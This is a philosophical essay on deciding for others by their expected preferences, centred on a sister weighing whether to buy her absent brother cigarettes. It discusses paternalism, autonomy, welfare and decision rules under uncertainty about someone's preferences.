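# Acting on the preferences people are expected to have, and the objection that this entrenches bad ones

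## The rule and the objection to it

People often have to make decisions for someone else. A daughter agrees to surgery for her unconscious father, a parent picks a school, and an employer decides whether to enroll new staff in the pension plan by default. They can choose what they think is best for the other person, or what that person wants, even if it looks like a mistake. Philosophers and economists have argued over these two approaches since at least the nineteenth century, usually under the heading of paternalism. When nobody can ask the person, anyone taking the second approach has to predict what the person wants.

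A woman is shopping for her brother, who is travelling home from a long trip. She cannot reach him, and he has left no list. She can see from the shop's records that eighteen of his last twenty orders included a carton of cigarettes. She would rather he didn't smoke. Should she buy the cigarettes?

One view is that someone who acts for another person, and cannot leave the decision to them, should follow the preference that person most probably has, given the evidence. This is the person's *expected preference*. *Deference* means deciding what to do for another person by their preference rather than by one's own view of what is good for them. The rule, which has no established name, applies in three situations.

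The preference may be unknown, as when the brother has a view about the cigarettes but his sister cannot find out what it is. The philosopher Kalle Grill, in *Respect for what?* (2015), discusses a harder example, an unconscious Jehovah's Witness who needs a blood transfusion. Preferences are mental states, so a doctor can only infer them from behaviour and circumstances. Since most Witnesses reject such transfusions, Grill thinks the doctor may assume that this patient does too, unless there is evidence otherwise.

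The preference may also not exist yet. Decision theorists often assume that a person's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change* (2023), doubt that real people are like this. Someone browsing a film streaming service hardly has a ranking for every pair of films, and forms one only while deciding what to watch. If the shop is out of the brother's brand and has only two he has never heard of, there may be no fact about which he prefers. His sister can at best predict which he would come to prefer.

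Finally, the act may change the preference. Suppose the brother half gave up smoking on his trip. A carton on the kitchen table could determine whether he still smokes in the spring. Lawmakers have the same problem. Sunstein (2020) notes in *Behavioral Welfare Economics* that preferences may depend on the legal rules themselves, and that they change in ways people don't foresee, as when a keen meat-eater comes to love salad and despise meat. The one-sentence rule doesn't cover this case, because the brother's preference before the carton arrives may differ from his preference afterwards, and "most probable" does not settle which one to act on.

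Two published principles resemble the rule but differ from it. Sunstein wants regulators to presume in favour of people's choices about their own lives, provided that the choosers know enough and are reasonably free of bias, and he lets evidence about welfare rebut the presumption. But his principle applies to choices people have actually made, and the sister has no such choice to follow. Franklin-Hall (2024), in *Remaining True to Ourselves*, starts from the common thought that anyone choosing in another person's best interests should take some guidance from that person's values, and asks which values count once dementia has weakened the person's attachment to the old ones. There, values help to identify the person's best interests, whereas under deference the preference settles the matter even where it conflicts with those interests.

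### Preference and choice

A *preference* is a person's overall ranking of one option against another, such as tea over coffee or a career in accounting over one in academia. Grill takes this definition from the philosopher Daniel Hausman. The ranking counts as a preference whatever it is based on, and moral principle, self-interest and impulse can all contribute to it. A *standing preference* is one that a person holds over time, as opposed to a passing impulse.

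On Grill's account, people make a *choice* whenever they act while believing that they could have acted differently. The brother's twenty orders are choices, and we infer from them that he prefers having cigarettes to not having them.

Not everyone accepts the distinction. Economists have commonly treated talk of preference as shorthand for behaviour. As Strohmaier and Messerli describe revealed preference theory, a person strictly prefers one thing to another if and only if they never choose the second when both are available. By that definition, the brother's two orders without a carton would count against a strict preference for cigarettes, unless he still had some at home and so faced a different pair of options. Strohmaier and Messerli reject this view and treat a preference as a mental state that compares two options and helps to cause the choice. On their account, the orders are good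 evidence of his preference in this case, but he could have placed every one of them while preferring, overall, to have stopped.

The classic illustration of the gap between choice and preference comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). A man starts to cross a bridge that an onlooker knows to be unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. Mill thinks the onlooker may pull him back without any real infringement of his liberty, because liberty is doing what one wants and the man does not want to fall into the water. An onlooker who respected only the man's choice to cross, and not his preference to stay safe, would let him drown.

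Mill keeps this permission narrow. When harm is possible but not certain, only the man himself can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk, so others should warn him and then let him go. The exceptions are children, the delirious, and people too excited or absorbed to think. The harm from cigarettes is a risk, not a certainty, and an adult who has smoked for years has presumably seen the warnings. The sister therefore can't rely on the bridge example alone. She would need some reason to think that her brother's orders misrepresent what he wants.

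Grill points out that the man on the bridge probably does prefer crossing to taking another route, since he believes the bridge is safe. He also prefers not to fall, and he doesn't realise that he cannot satisfy both preferences. Grill proposes weighing such preferences by their intensity, roughly by how much the person would give up for each. The preference against falling then easily outweighs the preference for crossing. Similarly, the brother may want the next cigarette and also want to be rid of the habit. His order history contains a lot of information about his desire for cigarettes and almost none about his desire to quit.

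A person can also have a preference when she has no choice to make. In another of Grill's examples, a hiker has come without outdoor clothing and must borrow a jacket. Her hosts know that she always prefers a fashionable, impractical jacket to a windproof one, even on a hike, and she regards the decision as theirs. Grill thinks they have some reason to lend her the fashionable one. This case closely resembles the shopping case, except that the harm is discomfort rather than disease.

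Predicting a choice and predicting a preference can give different answers. A woman in a restaurant would order the salad, out of concern for animals or for her health, though she would enjoy the steak more. If a friend has to order for her, Grill thinks the right dish probably depends on whether the friend is acting as her proxy or treating her to dinner. The sister is closer to a proxy, since the kitchen she is filling is her brother's.

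### A person's good, and paternalism

The woman who gives up steak for the sake of animals is acting on her *conception of the good*, her view of what is worth pursuing in life, which may include more than her own welfare. Her *prudential good* is narrower and covers only what makes her life go well for her. People can be wrong about their prudential good, and they can knowingly give it up for something else.

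*Paternalism* is interfering with a person's choice for that person's own good. Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism* (1972), the usual starting point, defines it roughly as interference with someone's liberty of action that is justified only by reasons about that person's welfare, happiness, needs, interests or values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* (2005) adds that the interference is against the person's will.

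Leaving the carton on the shelf does not seem to interfere with the brother's liberty, since he can still walk to the shop when he gets home. Dworkin similarly sets aside policies that don't restrict liberty, even when their defenders have paternalistic reasons for them, such as giving poor people goods instead of cash because they might spend the cash on the wrong things. The sister could therefore accept all of Mill's arguments against interference and still decline to buy the cigarettes, so the rule demands more than a ban on paternalism. It also needs something like Grill's view of respect, on which respecting a preference means taking oneself to have some reason to satisfy it, sometimes by helping. Why anyone would have such a reason is a separate and disputed question.

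Sunstein distinguishes *means paternalism*, which corrects how people pursue their own aims, from *ends paternalism*, which promotes aims they do not have. His model of means paternalism is a GPS device, since the driver picks the destination and the device only finds the route. In another example, which he borrows from the economist Douglas Bernheim, Norma prefers apples to pears but picks the box with the pear by mistake. Someone who switches the boxes gives her what she wanted.

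The line between means paternalism and ends paternalism is harder to draw than these examples suggest. Sunstein doubts that apples are anyone's ultimate aim, and thinks that regulators are almost always dealing with judgements about means. Dworkin's motorcyclist shows a different difficulty. A rider who refuses a helmet still values his safety. Either he underestimates the risk, in which case a helmet law corrects his means, or he understands it and ranks the pleasure of riding bareheaded higher. In the second case, the law replaces his ranking with another. If a preference is an overall ranking, this is ends paternalism, even though he values safety. Franklin-Hall's problem is closely related, because the rider's ranking may be different in ten years.

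This matters because people who intervene tend to describe what they do as help with means. A *nudge* changes how options are presented to steer choice, without removing any or making them expensive or difficult to choose. Its best-known advocates, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, defend nudges as leaving people better off by their own standards. Scoccia (2018), in *Paternalisms and Nudges*, argues that Thaler and Sunstein fail to take people's true preferences seriously, and that nudges against habits such as overeating will often be ends paternalism. The sister could make the same mistake. Leaving out the carton helps her brother towards his own aim if he wants to quit and orders out of habit, but if he has thought about it and wants to smoke, she is acting on her own aim.

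### Two kinds of objectionable preference

An *objectionable preference* is one that harms its holder or wrongs other people. Harming other people is not enough. In Mill's example, whoever comes top in a competitive examination harms the other candidates, but they have no complaint unless the winner used fraud, treachery or force.

If the brother smokes alone, his preference for cigarettes harms only him. But if he pays for them with money he owes for his children's support, anyone who buys the carton with that money helps take it from the children, who have a claim to it. His preference may be the same in both cases. Mill argues similarly that the law should not ordinarily interfere with drunkenness, but that a man once convicted of drunken violence commits an offence against others if he gets drunk again.

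The case against deference is different for each kind of preference. If a preference harms only the brother, his sister can object only by appealing to his own good. She has to be right that smoking is bad for him on balance, and she has to explain why being right entitles her to act on it. He can answer that she has misjudged his life, or that he is entitled to misjudge it himself. Mill's first maxim supports him. It holds that people are not accountable to society for conduct that concerns nobody's interests but their own, though others may advise, persuade or avoid them.

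Arguments against paternalism don't help him with the children's money. His sister needs no opinion about what makes his life go well, because the complaint is the children's and he cannot waive it for them. The case falls under Mill's second maxim, under which people are accountable for conduct that damages the interests of others, and Mill would allow society to compel a father to support his children. The open questions are how serious the wrong is and whether a sister doing the shopping is the right person to prevent it.

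Dworkin's discussion of cigarette manufacturers gives a reason to keep the two kinds separate, even if the sister can be said to harm her brother by supplying him. He argues that a ban on making cigarettes would be paternalism because smokers could choose to avoid the harm, whereas the victims of pollution cannot. He calls this paternalism "impure" because it restricts some people to protect others from their own choices.

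### The objection

Suppose the sister buys the carton and is right that her brother wants it. He comes home, finds it, and goes on smoking for years, though he might have stopped if there had been no cigarettes there. By satisfying his preference, she may have helped to keep it going.

Kloeg (2013) describes a similar worry in *Respecting Preferences*, an article in a student philosophy journal. A theorist of justice thinks that she should respect a certain woman's preference, but also that the preference produces injustice by further entrenching unjust role patterns in society. Kloeg holds that neither thought automatically overrides the other. In his example, a pattern across a whole society becomes entrenched, whereas in the shopping case it is one man's preference. In that case, *entrenchment* means that a preference becomes stronger, or harder to revise, because others act on it.

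1. Someone who defers serves the preference that the other person most probably has.
2. Serving a preference strengthens it.
3. Some of the preferences that people most probably have are objectionable.
4. So someone who defers strengthens some objectionable preferences.

Premise 1 is close to a definition of deference, but it holds only if the prediction is correct, which is an empirical question. If the brother has quit, his sister doesn't satisfy any preference of his by buying the carton, though she might revive an old one.

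Premise 2 is an empirical claim, and it could be true of cigarettes but false of bread. If it is true of only some preferences, the conclusion follows only if those include objectionable ones. "Strengthens" means "makes stronger than it would otherwise have been", so anyone testing the premise has to choose a *baseline*, usually what would happen if nobody acted on the preference.

Premise 3 combines questions of fact and value. What people want is a factual question, while whether a preference wrongs others is a moral one. Whether a preference harms the person who holds it depends partly on medical facts and partly on what makes a life go well.

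The conclusion is only a claim about effects. "She should not buy the cigarettes" follows only with a further moral premise, that people should not strengthen objectionable preferences when they can avoid it, or at least that this reason outweighs the reasons for deferring. A defender of the rule can accept all four numbered steps and reject this premise. Rejecting it is easier when the brother is risking his own health than when the money belongs to his children.

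## Why a person's preferences would deserve respect

How much the sister should worry about strengthening her brother's habit depends partly on how strong her reason is for deferring to him. Philosophers have given several reasons for following other people's preferences. Some apply to any preference people have, and others only to preferences they have made their own or that are good for them. Since the sister is working from shop records, she also needs a reason that holds when she can only estimate what her brother wants.

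### Respect for choices and for preferences

Grill distinguishes respecting a person, which means attending to her will, from caring about her, which means attending to her well-being. He leaves open why respect ultimately matters. Kantian liberals trace its importance to the dignity of rational beings, and followers of Mill to the good effects of letting people run their own lives. Grill asks which part of a person's will we should respect. This question arises mainly because people hold false beliefs, fail to do what they most prefer, and rank the same options differently depending on the order in which they see them, so their choices and preferences don't always coincide.

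A *respect monist* thinks that only one aspect of the will deserves respect. The economist Robert Sugden takes this view of public policy. He grants that people's choices don't reveal coherent preferences but thinks policy should respect the choices anyway. Grill argues against monism by looking for a choice without a preference, and then for a preference without a choice.

A man in a cafeteria is indifferent between two hummus wraps and takes the one on the left. A colleague removes it from his tray and replaces it with the other. The man is no worse off, and he never preferred the left one, but the swap is still disrespectful, which is the only reason it could work as a joke. The disrespect is greater when more is at stake. If a buyer studies two houses in detail, finds that their different advantages balance exactly, and buys one, interfering with the purchase would be quite disrespectful,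 even for the sake of his well-being.

One could reply that the colleague does frustrate a preference, the one against interference. Grill agrees that people usually have this preference, but he thinks that a buyer who wouldn't mind the interference would still suffer some disrespect. This is the weakest step in the argument, because it is hard to say what complaint such a buyer has. A reader who sees none can go on respecting preferences alone.

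The hiker who would like to borrow the fashionable jacket has a preference but has made no choice. The jacket does nothing for her well-being, so Grill thinks the reason to lend it comes from her preference alone. Sugden would object that most people identify with the self that buys and sells, and seldom with the self that makes plans. Grill answers that anyone who says "I am my acting self" is already reflecting on her life as a whole. She will then notice how many of her choices rest on mistakes, and will have no reason to side with those choices against her preferences.

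Grill concludes that both deserve respect because both are part of who we are. He then gives extra weight to what he calls *true preferences*, which are preferences the person already has and that could all be satisfied together in the world as it is. To find them, we consider only the preferences that our own behaviour would affect, drop any that cannot be satisfied, and drop the less intense of any two that conflict. For example, Jocasta was the woman Oedipus most wanted as his wife, and his mother was the woman he least wanted. Since Jocasta was his mother, at least one of these preferences must be dropped.

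The test is deliberately weak. A man who prefers to stay indoors because he wrongly believes there is a storm has a true preference, since he can stay indoors. A patient who prefers to be cured by a treatment that doesn't work has a preference that nothing could satisfy. Grill avoids the more familiar test of what a person would want if she knew everything, because an endless number of facts might change her mind, and the resulting preferences might have little to do with her.

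He needs the concept of true preferences to handle a harder version of Mill's bridge case. A man runs onto an unsafe bridge because he believes that crossing it is the only way to save his family from ruin, but crossing would not save them. If we weigh his preferences by intensity, his wish to save them outweighs his wish to live, and we should let him go, which seems callous. Since nothing can satisfy the wish to save them, it is not a true preference, and his wish to live gives us a reason to stop him.

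Grill argues for respecting the preferences people actually have, so on this account the sister's estimate is only evidence of what her brother prefers. People can have a preference without thinking about it at the time, so the brother can be asleep on the plane and still prefer to have cigarettes. The account therefore supports acting on a prediction when the preference already exists, but gives much less support when it has yet to form, as with the two unfamiliar brands.

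Grill's account covers preferences that harm the people who hold them. He lets us criticise how someone came to want a thing, but he doesn't think the criticism cancels our reason to respect the preference. But the brother may want both to smoke and to have healthy lungs at seventy. Smoking only raises the risk of disease, so he might get both, and what matters is how he ranks smoking with that risk against a safer life without it. If he would give up more for the safer life, respect for his preferences is itself a reason not to buy the carton. Grill doubts that any principle settles how to balance choices, actual preferences and true preferences when they conflict.

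### Autonomy

Valdman (2007) gives a stricter account in *Respecting Persons, Respecting Preferences*. He argues that the state must respect its citizens as persons, which includes helping them satisfy their autonomous preferences. The obligation to help is prima facie, meaning that other considerations can outweigh it. On his account, only autonomous preferences warrant this respect, because whatever makes a preference autonomous also makes it worthy of respect.

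Valdman contrasts Mary, who wants to paint for a living, with Jim, who prefers detective fiction to biographies. Mary's preference has no suspicious origin, it fits her character and values, and she has good reasons for it. Jim acquired his preference in the wrong way, it doesn't fit his character, and he has no strong reasons for it. Intuitively, the state has a reason to help Mary that it doesn't have to help Jim. Valdman picked painting and detective stories because neither seems to have a moral dimension. Readers who suspect that painting is the worthier pursuit can imagine that Mary and Jim want the same thing but came to want it in different ways.

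Philosophers disagree about which of Mary's advantages makes a preference autonomous. Some look at its history, others at whether it fits the person's character and values, and others at whether it responds to reasons. Suppose the brother started smoking at fourteen because older boys pressed him to. He now thinks of a cigarette after dinner as one of the good things in his life, and he would stop at once if a scan found something on his lung. The history of his preference counts against its autonomy, but its fit with his values and its response to reasons count in favour. His sister can't tell whether he is more like Mary or like Jim without settling the dispute.

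The uncertainty of her prediction is also a problem. Suppose she is 90 per cent sure that her brother wants cigarettes, and thinks that if he does, there is an even chance that the preference is autonomous. The probability that she would be serving an autonomous preference is then 0.9 × 0.5, or 45 per cent. So she can correctly judge what he most probably wants and still, more likely than not, have no reason of Valdman's kind to provide it.

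Medical ethicists face a similar difficulty with patients who cannot speak for themselves. *Precedent Autonomy and Surrogate Decisionmaking After Severe Brain Injury* discusses Brudney and Lantos's distinction between two components of autonomy. *Agency* is the capacity to choose for reasons, which a person exercises in every choice. *Authenticity* means building one's life around one's own distinctive beliefs and values, which takes many decisions. Brudney and Lantos think we should respect a refusal of life-saving treatment only when it is consistent with the patient's authenticity, because merely letting someone exercise a choice does not seem to them more valuable than saving her life.

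An absent or unconscious person is not exercising agency over the question, so if autonomy is the reason for following a predicted preference, that reason has to rest on the person's earlier choices or on authenticity. The brother's twenty orders are earlier choices, but what a man orders every week may have little to do with the values he lives by. Even good evidence of those values can go out of date. Some patients with severe brain injuries are aware but unable to respond, and *Precedent Autonomy and Surrogate Decisionmaking After Severe Brain Injury* warns against deferring to their past decisions and values if they still have beliefs and desires about how their lives should go.

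If the brother's preference passes the test, it has a claim to respect even if following it would harm him, because Valdman does not base the duty on well-being. He accepts that one state of the world can be better than another without being better for anyone in it. He calls the duty quite strong, though he treats immoral autonomous preferences as a separate problem. He also rejects the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's view that only preferences for one's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities deserve political consideration. So the woman who orders salad for the sake of animals would have a claim to help in following her preference, as would the man who wants a cigarette.

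The duty described so far falls on the state, but the sister is a private individual. Valdman thinks everyone has a moral reason to respect other people's autonomous preferences, but he leaves open whether this amounts to an obligation. He cites the philosopher Shelly Kagan, who argues that we must do whatever we have a moral reason to do unless other moral reasons outweigh it. If Kagan is right, the sister has to buy the cigarettes unless she has a stronger moral reason not to.

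### Deference and beneficence

Danny Scoccia, the critic of nudges, distinguishes his principle of deference to other people's conceptions of the good from the duty of beneficence, the duty to promote what is good for them. The difference is easy to miss because most people's conceptions of the good include a fair amount of their own welfare.

An elderly woman has given a tenth of her pension to the lifeboat service for thirty years, including winters when she could not afford to heat her house. She gives because she thinks people drowning at sea matter more than a warm sitting room, and has never thought that giving makes her better off. This winter she is in hospital and cannot communicate, her nephew manages her bank account, and the yearly gift is due. If he is trying to do what is best for her, he should keep the money for the heating bill she will come home to, but if he is deferring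 to her conception of the good, he should send it. He can't resolve this conflict by saying that the gift will make her happy, since she may never learn whether he sent it.

If a person's life goes well when her informed preferences come true, and respecting her means helping her act on those same preferences, then respect and care may seem to require the same things. Grill, crediting Scoccia, answers that the two differ in how they treat time. Well-being is neutral between times in a life, so a year of illness at seventy counts as much as one at thirty. Respect concerns only the preferences that a person has now or had in the past. If a man of thirty is certain to wish one day that he had saved for his retirement, his comfort in old age already matters to anyone concerned with his well-being, but his future wish does not yet call for respect.

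Scoccia's principle suits prediction better than the case of the two unfamiliar brands might suggest. The nephew can base his prediction on thirty years of gifts, and a person's conception of the good tends to change more slowly than their tastes. The principle also covers preferences that harm the person who holds them, since deference to the old woman requires the nephew to accept her cold winters.

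But it doesn't cover everything a person wants. The brother may regard smoking as one of the pleasures that make his life worth living, a possibility that bears on whether smoking can be rational, as Scoccia has discussed. If so, his sister should defer to him. If he smokes out of habit and thinks it a waste of money, his conception of the good gives her no reason to buy the carton and may give her a reason not to.

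### Welfare

A more ordinary reason to give people what they want is that it is usually good for them. Mill thought that people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. That makes a preference good evidence of what would benefit someone, though other evidence can outweigh it. A predicted preference is weaker evidence, because the sister would be estimating her brother's opinion, which is itself only a guide to what is good for him.

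A bolder claim implies that the person cannot be wrong in this way. Kious (2016), in *Respect for autonomy*, calls it the *agent-constitution of the good*. On this view, an autonomous person determines what is best for her, rather than merely knowing it, through her desires, goals and other aims. His example is a woman with diabetes who autonomously chooses not to take insulin. Forcing the treatment on her would be inappropriate, and if agent-constitution is true, insulin isn't even in her interest.

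The bolder claim goes well beyond what doctors ordinarily mean by respecting autonomy. *The Euthyphro Dilemma, Assisted Dying, and a Virtue Ethics Approach to Autonomy* describes this principle in clinical practice as an obligation not to interfere with a patient who is acting on her own beliefs and values. Many people treat it as overriding, although Beauchamp and Childress, who made it one of their four principles of biomedical ethics, insist that it has no such priority. A doctor can accept even the overriding version and still believe that the woman is making a terrible mistake. If agent-constitution is true, there may be no mistake, and respect and care never conflict.

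Kious argues that agent-constitution is false and that autonomous people can be mistaken about their good, even when it seems to depend only on their aims. He thinks agent-constitution looks true because we usually test it on decisions that affect only the person making them, and in those cases we fail to notice the constraints on what is good for her.

The force of the insulin case against agent-constitution depends on what the woman knows. If she underestimates what untreated diabetes does, a defender can easily reply that she has only misjudged the means to her own aims. She wants to keep her sight and will probably lose it without insulin, so insulin is good for her by those aims. The case is harder to answer if she understands that she may go blind and die early and still ranks refusal first. The defender then has to say that blindness and an early death are not bad for her on balance.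 It is easier to believe that the decision is bad for her but still hers to make.

The woman who gave to the lifeboats is a further problem for the view that a person's aims determine her good. If they do, going without heating was good for her and her gifts were no sacrifice, though she would say they were. A defender could count only her aims for her own life, not her aims for people at sea. But a preference is an overall ranking that combines both sorts of aim, so nobody could then tell what is good for her just from what she prefers. The sister, for example, would have to find out why her brother wants the cigarettes as well as whether he does.

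Governments can't wait for philosophers to settle what welfare is, so Haybron and Tiberius (2015), in *Well-Being Policy*, propose *pragmatic subjectivism*. They think officials should promote what the people concerned see as good for them, which may be pleasure for one person and excellence for another, without assuming any theory of well-being. Their reason is respect for persons. They don't claim that people's values determine their welfare, so the insulin case is no objection to them. On their view, policy should follow the patient's values even if she is wrong about her good.

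They use "values" to mean the things people see as bearing on their own well-being, as distinct from mere preferences. If the brother values a long life and thinks smoking is bad for him, a pragmatic subjectivist would want policy to promote the long life, even if he keeps ordering cigarettes. If he thinks a shorter life with cigarettes is better for him, the subjectivist would want policy to respect that, even if it is worse for him according to the true theory of welfare. The proposal doesn't cover the woman's lifeboat gifts, because she doesn't make them for her own well-being.

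Officials can follow predicted values because surveys reveal something about what a population cares about, although the averages will be wrong for many individuals. It is less clear that a sister has to be as restrained as a government. Her only power over her brother is choosing what goes in the basket, and he might reasonably expect her to have views about his health.

### The cigarettes

Suppose the sister has predicted her brother's preference correctly. He took up smoking as an adult, knows the risks, and thinks the pleasure is worth a few years of his life. His preference is as good a candidate for respect as any, because it is informed, autonomous, and part of his conception of the good. Respect for him gives her a reason to buy the carton, but concern for his welfare gives her a reason to leave it if she is right that he would be better off without it. The two support the same choice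 only if his aims determine what is good for him, as agent-constitution implies.

She would also look for different evidence depending on her reason. If she is concerned for his welfare, she should read about lung disease, and a study showing that smoking is unusually dangerous for people with his medical history could change her mind even if it would not change his. If she wants to respect his will, she should try to remember what he said last spring about giving up. If the carton keeps him smoking for ten more years, the harm to his welfare in all ten is a reason against it. But respecting his will means considering only the preferences he has now or had before, not the cravings of those later years.

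Respecting the brother's preferences doesn't always mean buying him cigarettes. Suppose he is eighty-eight and has a few months to live. His doctor says that smoking can hardly hurt him now, and he would enjoy it. But he promised his late wife that he would never smoke again, and he wants to keep the promise more than he wants a cigarette. If keeping the promise does nothing for his welfare, concern for his welfare alone would give his sister a reason to buy him a carton, but she should not buy it if she respects his preference.

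## Choosing by a predicted preference

Someone with a good reason to follow another person's preferences may still have evidence for several different guesses about them. One way to proceed, the *most-probable rule*, is to act on whichever preference is likeliest. Another, the *weighted rule*, is to consider every preference the person might have and weight each by how probable it is and how strong it would be. Following a person's expected preference, in the sense defined earlier, means using the most-probable rule. (Decision theorists also use "expected" for probability-weighted averages, which belong to the weighted rule.)

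A son has to choose a nursing-home room for his mother, who is too ill to answer questions. Room A is on the ground floor and opens onto a garden. Room B is upstairs. She loves gardens, but burglars once broke into her house, and for years afterwards she was too afraid to sleep on a ground floor. He thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that she has got over this fear. If she has, she values A at 10 and B at 9. If she hasn't, she values A at 0 and B at 10.

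Under the most-probable rule he takes A, because she probably prefers it. Under the weighted rule he works out an average for each room:

- A: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6
- B: 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 10 = 9.4

He therefore takes B. If he wrongly picks B she loses very little, and if he wrongly picks A she lies awake.

The weighted rule needs more information than the most-probable rule, for which the son only has to know which room she would rank higher in each case. For the weighted rule, he has to compare how strongly she would prefer A in one case with how strongly she would prefer B in the other. B wins if her preference for B when still afraid is more than 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as strong as her preference for A when not afraid. With these figures, it is ten times as strong. But if he had written her frightened values as 0 and 1 instead of 0 and 10, A would win by 6 to 5.8, even though her ranking of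 the rooms in that case would be the same. He therefore has to measure the strength of her preferences in both cases in the same unit.

Grill's measure of intensity, what a person would give up, could supply it. Perhaps she would pay an extra £5 a week for the garden if she is calm, and an extra £50 to be upstairs if she is frightened. Money presumably matters to her about as much either way, so he can compare the two sums. This is easier than comparing two people, since both guesses are about the same woman, with the same pension and mostly the same tastes.

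The two rules can also disagree about the cigarettes. Suppose the sister thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that her brother wants them and a 10 per cent chance that he quit smoking during his trip. If he wants them and she doesn't buy them, he has to walk to the shop. If he has quit and she buys them, he may start smoking again. Under the weighted rule, she doesn't buy them if risking a relapse is more than nine times as bad as the walk, which is plausible.

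The objection's first premise, that someone who defers serves the preference the other person most probably has, is therefore true of the most-probable rule but sometimes false of the weighted one. This makes the weighted rule less likely to entrench a bad habit. It also gives the sister a lot of discretion, because she estimates how much he would mind the carton. She would rather he didn't smoke, and she can always reach the answer she wants by guessing high enough.

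### An argument from moral uncertainty

Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, discusses a similar choice in ethics. Some people who are unsure which moral theory is correct follow the one they find most credible, an approach called My Favourite Theory. The usual objection is that this ignores how much is at stake on the other theories. Its defenders reply that comparing stakes requires an exchange rate between the theories' units of value, and that any such rate seems arbitrary. Gustafsson, who once co-wrote a defence of My Favourite Theory, now argues against it without using an exchange rate.

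Here is a slightly simplified version of his argument, applied to preferences. A daughter is deciding for her father, who has had a stroke. She thinks he is equally likely to put comfort or independence first. She is about to read some of his old letters, which will make one of the two 60 per cent likely. She can move him into her house, which is worth 5 to him if he puts comfort first and 1 if he puts independence first. She can leave him in his flat, where the figures are reversed. Or she can hire a daily carer, which is worth 4 to him either way.

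If she follows the most-probable rule, she moves him in when the letters suggest he puts comfort first and leaves him in the flat when they suggest he puts independence first. If he puts comfort first, the letters have a 60 per cent chance of suggesting so, and the rule gives him 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 on average, while the carer would give him 4. The figures are the same if he puts independence first. She can therefore know before opening the letters that the rule will serve him worse on average than the carer, *whichever* preference he has. She can know this without comparing how strong the two possible preferences would be.

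In general, if the letters raise one probability from ½ to ½ + ε, the rule yields 3 + 4ε, which is less than 4 when ε is below ¼. If the letters were right more than three-quarters of the time, she would do better by following them. Gustafsson's principle is that nobody should follow a plan if another available plan has a higher expected value according to every theory in which they have some credence.

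The same arithmetic applies to preferences, and the case against the most-probable rule may be stronger here. The father knew whether he cared more about comfort or independence. Either way, if he had foreseen that his daughter would rely on letters that are right only 60 per cent of the time, he would have had reason to tell her to hire the carer. A daughter who means to defer to him can hardly ignore that. The defence that exchange rates are arbitrary is also weaker, because there is usually some evidence of how much of one thing a person would give up for another, and nothing comparable for moral theories.

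One could object that the father is owed the decision he would have made, and that one he would have found nearly as good doesn't count. The figures 5, 4 and 1 would then be irrelevant, and the daughter should maximise her chance of matching his choice. This may appeal to someone who values deference out of respect for autonomy. It fits badly with deference for the sake of his welfare, since a decision he would have found nearly as good is then clearly better than one he would have found much worse.

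Even so, it isn't always possible to match what someone probably prefers. Suppose the sister thinks her brother is equally likely to rank white bread above rye above sourdough, rye above sourdough above white, or sourdough above white above rye. Then he probably prefers white to rye, rye to sourdough, and sourdough to white, each with a probability of two-thirds. Whichever loaf she picks, he probably prefers another. Gustafsson points out that doing whatever is most likely to be right leads to the same kind of circle as majority voting. The weighted rule can't produce a circle, because averages can always be ranked.

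Gustafsson also tests methods that give every theory equal influence, for instance by scoring its best available option 1 and its worst 0. These fail in his two-option cases too. He ends by suggesting that maximising expected value may be the best approach even if the exchange rates are partly arbitrary, provided one keeps the same rates throughout. The son would then make a rough guess at how much his mother minds ground floors and stick to it, which is better than ignoring how strong her fear is.

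### Whose attitude to risk

The daughter's calculation assumes that her father would judge a gamble by its average result. A father who liked taking risks might have told her to trust the letters after all, and a very cautious one might have wanted the carer even if the letters were right nine times in ten. Johanna Thoma, in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022), asks whether someone choosing for another person should adopt that person's attitude to risk. To isolate the question, she assumes that the chooser already knows what the other person values and how likely each outcome is.

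In her example, one treatment will certainly shorten a patient's life by two years. The other has a 10 per cent chance of shortening it by eighteen years and otherwise does not shorten it. The average loss from the risky treatment is 1.8 years, so a risk-neutral patient would choose it. A patient who dreads losing eighteen years might choose the certain loss instead. Many decision theorists now think that both choices are rational even if the two patients value each year of life equally.

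Opinions differ on what a doctor should do for the cautious patient. The philosopher Lara Buchak finds it intuitive that we must defer to a patient's attitude to risk if we know it. Luc Bovens thinks it reasonable to be more careful with other people's lives than they would be themselves. In practice, people's choices for others are only weakly related to what they predict those others would choose, according to a meta-analysis that Thoma cites.

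Thoma thinks the answer depends on what an attitude to risk is. Suppose a doctor gives the cautious patient the risky treatment and she loses no years of life. If she cares about her chances for their own sake, the doctor exposed her to something she disliked, and any reason to defer to her values is also a reason to defer to her caution. But if her caution is only her way of pursuing a long life, she got everything she wanted through a choice she wouldn't have made. Thoma compares this to a shopper who always takes the left of two identical lettuces. A friend who picks up the right-hand one for him doesn't disrespect him. A cautious person may even want someone bolder to act for her.

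The lettuce comparison makes the case against deference look easier than it is. The shopper doesn't mind which lettuce he gets, but many people would mind a great deal if someone gambled with eighteen years of their lives, even if they couldn't say whether they dislike the risk itself or only its possible result. Thoma allows that caution might be part of someone's character, or a considered resolution, and so matter more morally than a shopping habit. She doubts that this would settle the question, because an agent might still be free to act differently.

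If nobody knows the patient's attitude to risk, Buchak thinks the doctor should use the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable, since no reasonable person could then complain. Thoma replies that Buchak has not explained why excessive caution is any less open to complaint than excessive boldness. She also cites Hecht's argument that a gamble can be right for someone very badly off if it is their only chance of a decent life.

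### Aims that a person has not set

In the examples above, the mother, the father and the patient each have a preference that somebody else is trying to guess. The published work closest to the rule, Pettigrew's *Nudging for changing selves* (2022), asks when a government may nudge people whose aims are not yet set. An employee who pays £140 a month into a pension may never have considered how much her comfort at seventy matters to her compared with her comfort now. If she hasn't, and a change to the form leads her to pay £200, the employer has not helped her better pursue an aim she already had.

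Pettigrew distinguishes two positions that supporters of nudging might take. The first is that the government may nudge a person only if she *would* set her aim in a particular way given the chance, so that her aim is unset but determined, and the nudge points her towards the best means to that aim. The second is that the government may nudge her even if there is no fact about how she would set her aim. He accepts the first and rejects the second, mainly because the second would let governments shape their citizens' aims. If a nudge will also change what she values, he adds a test that weighs her values at different times.

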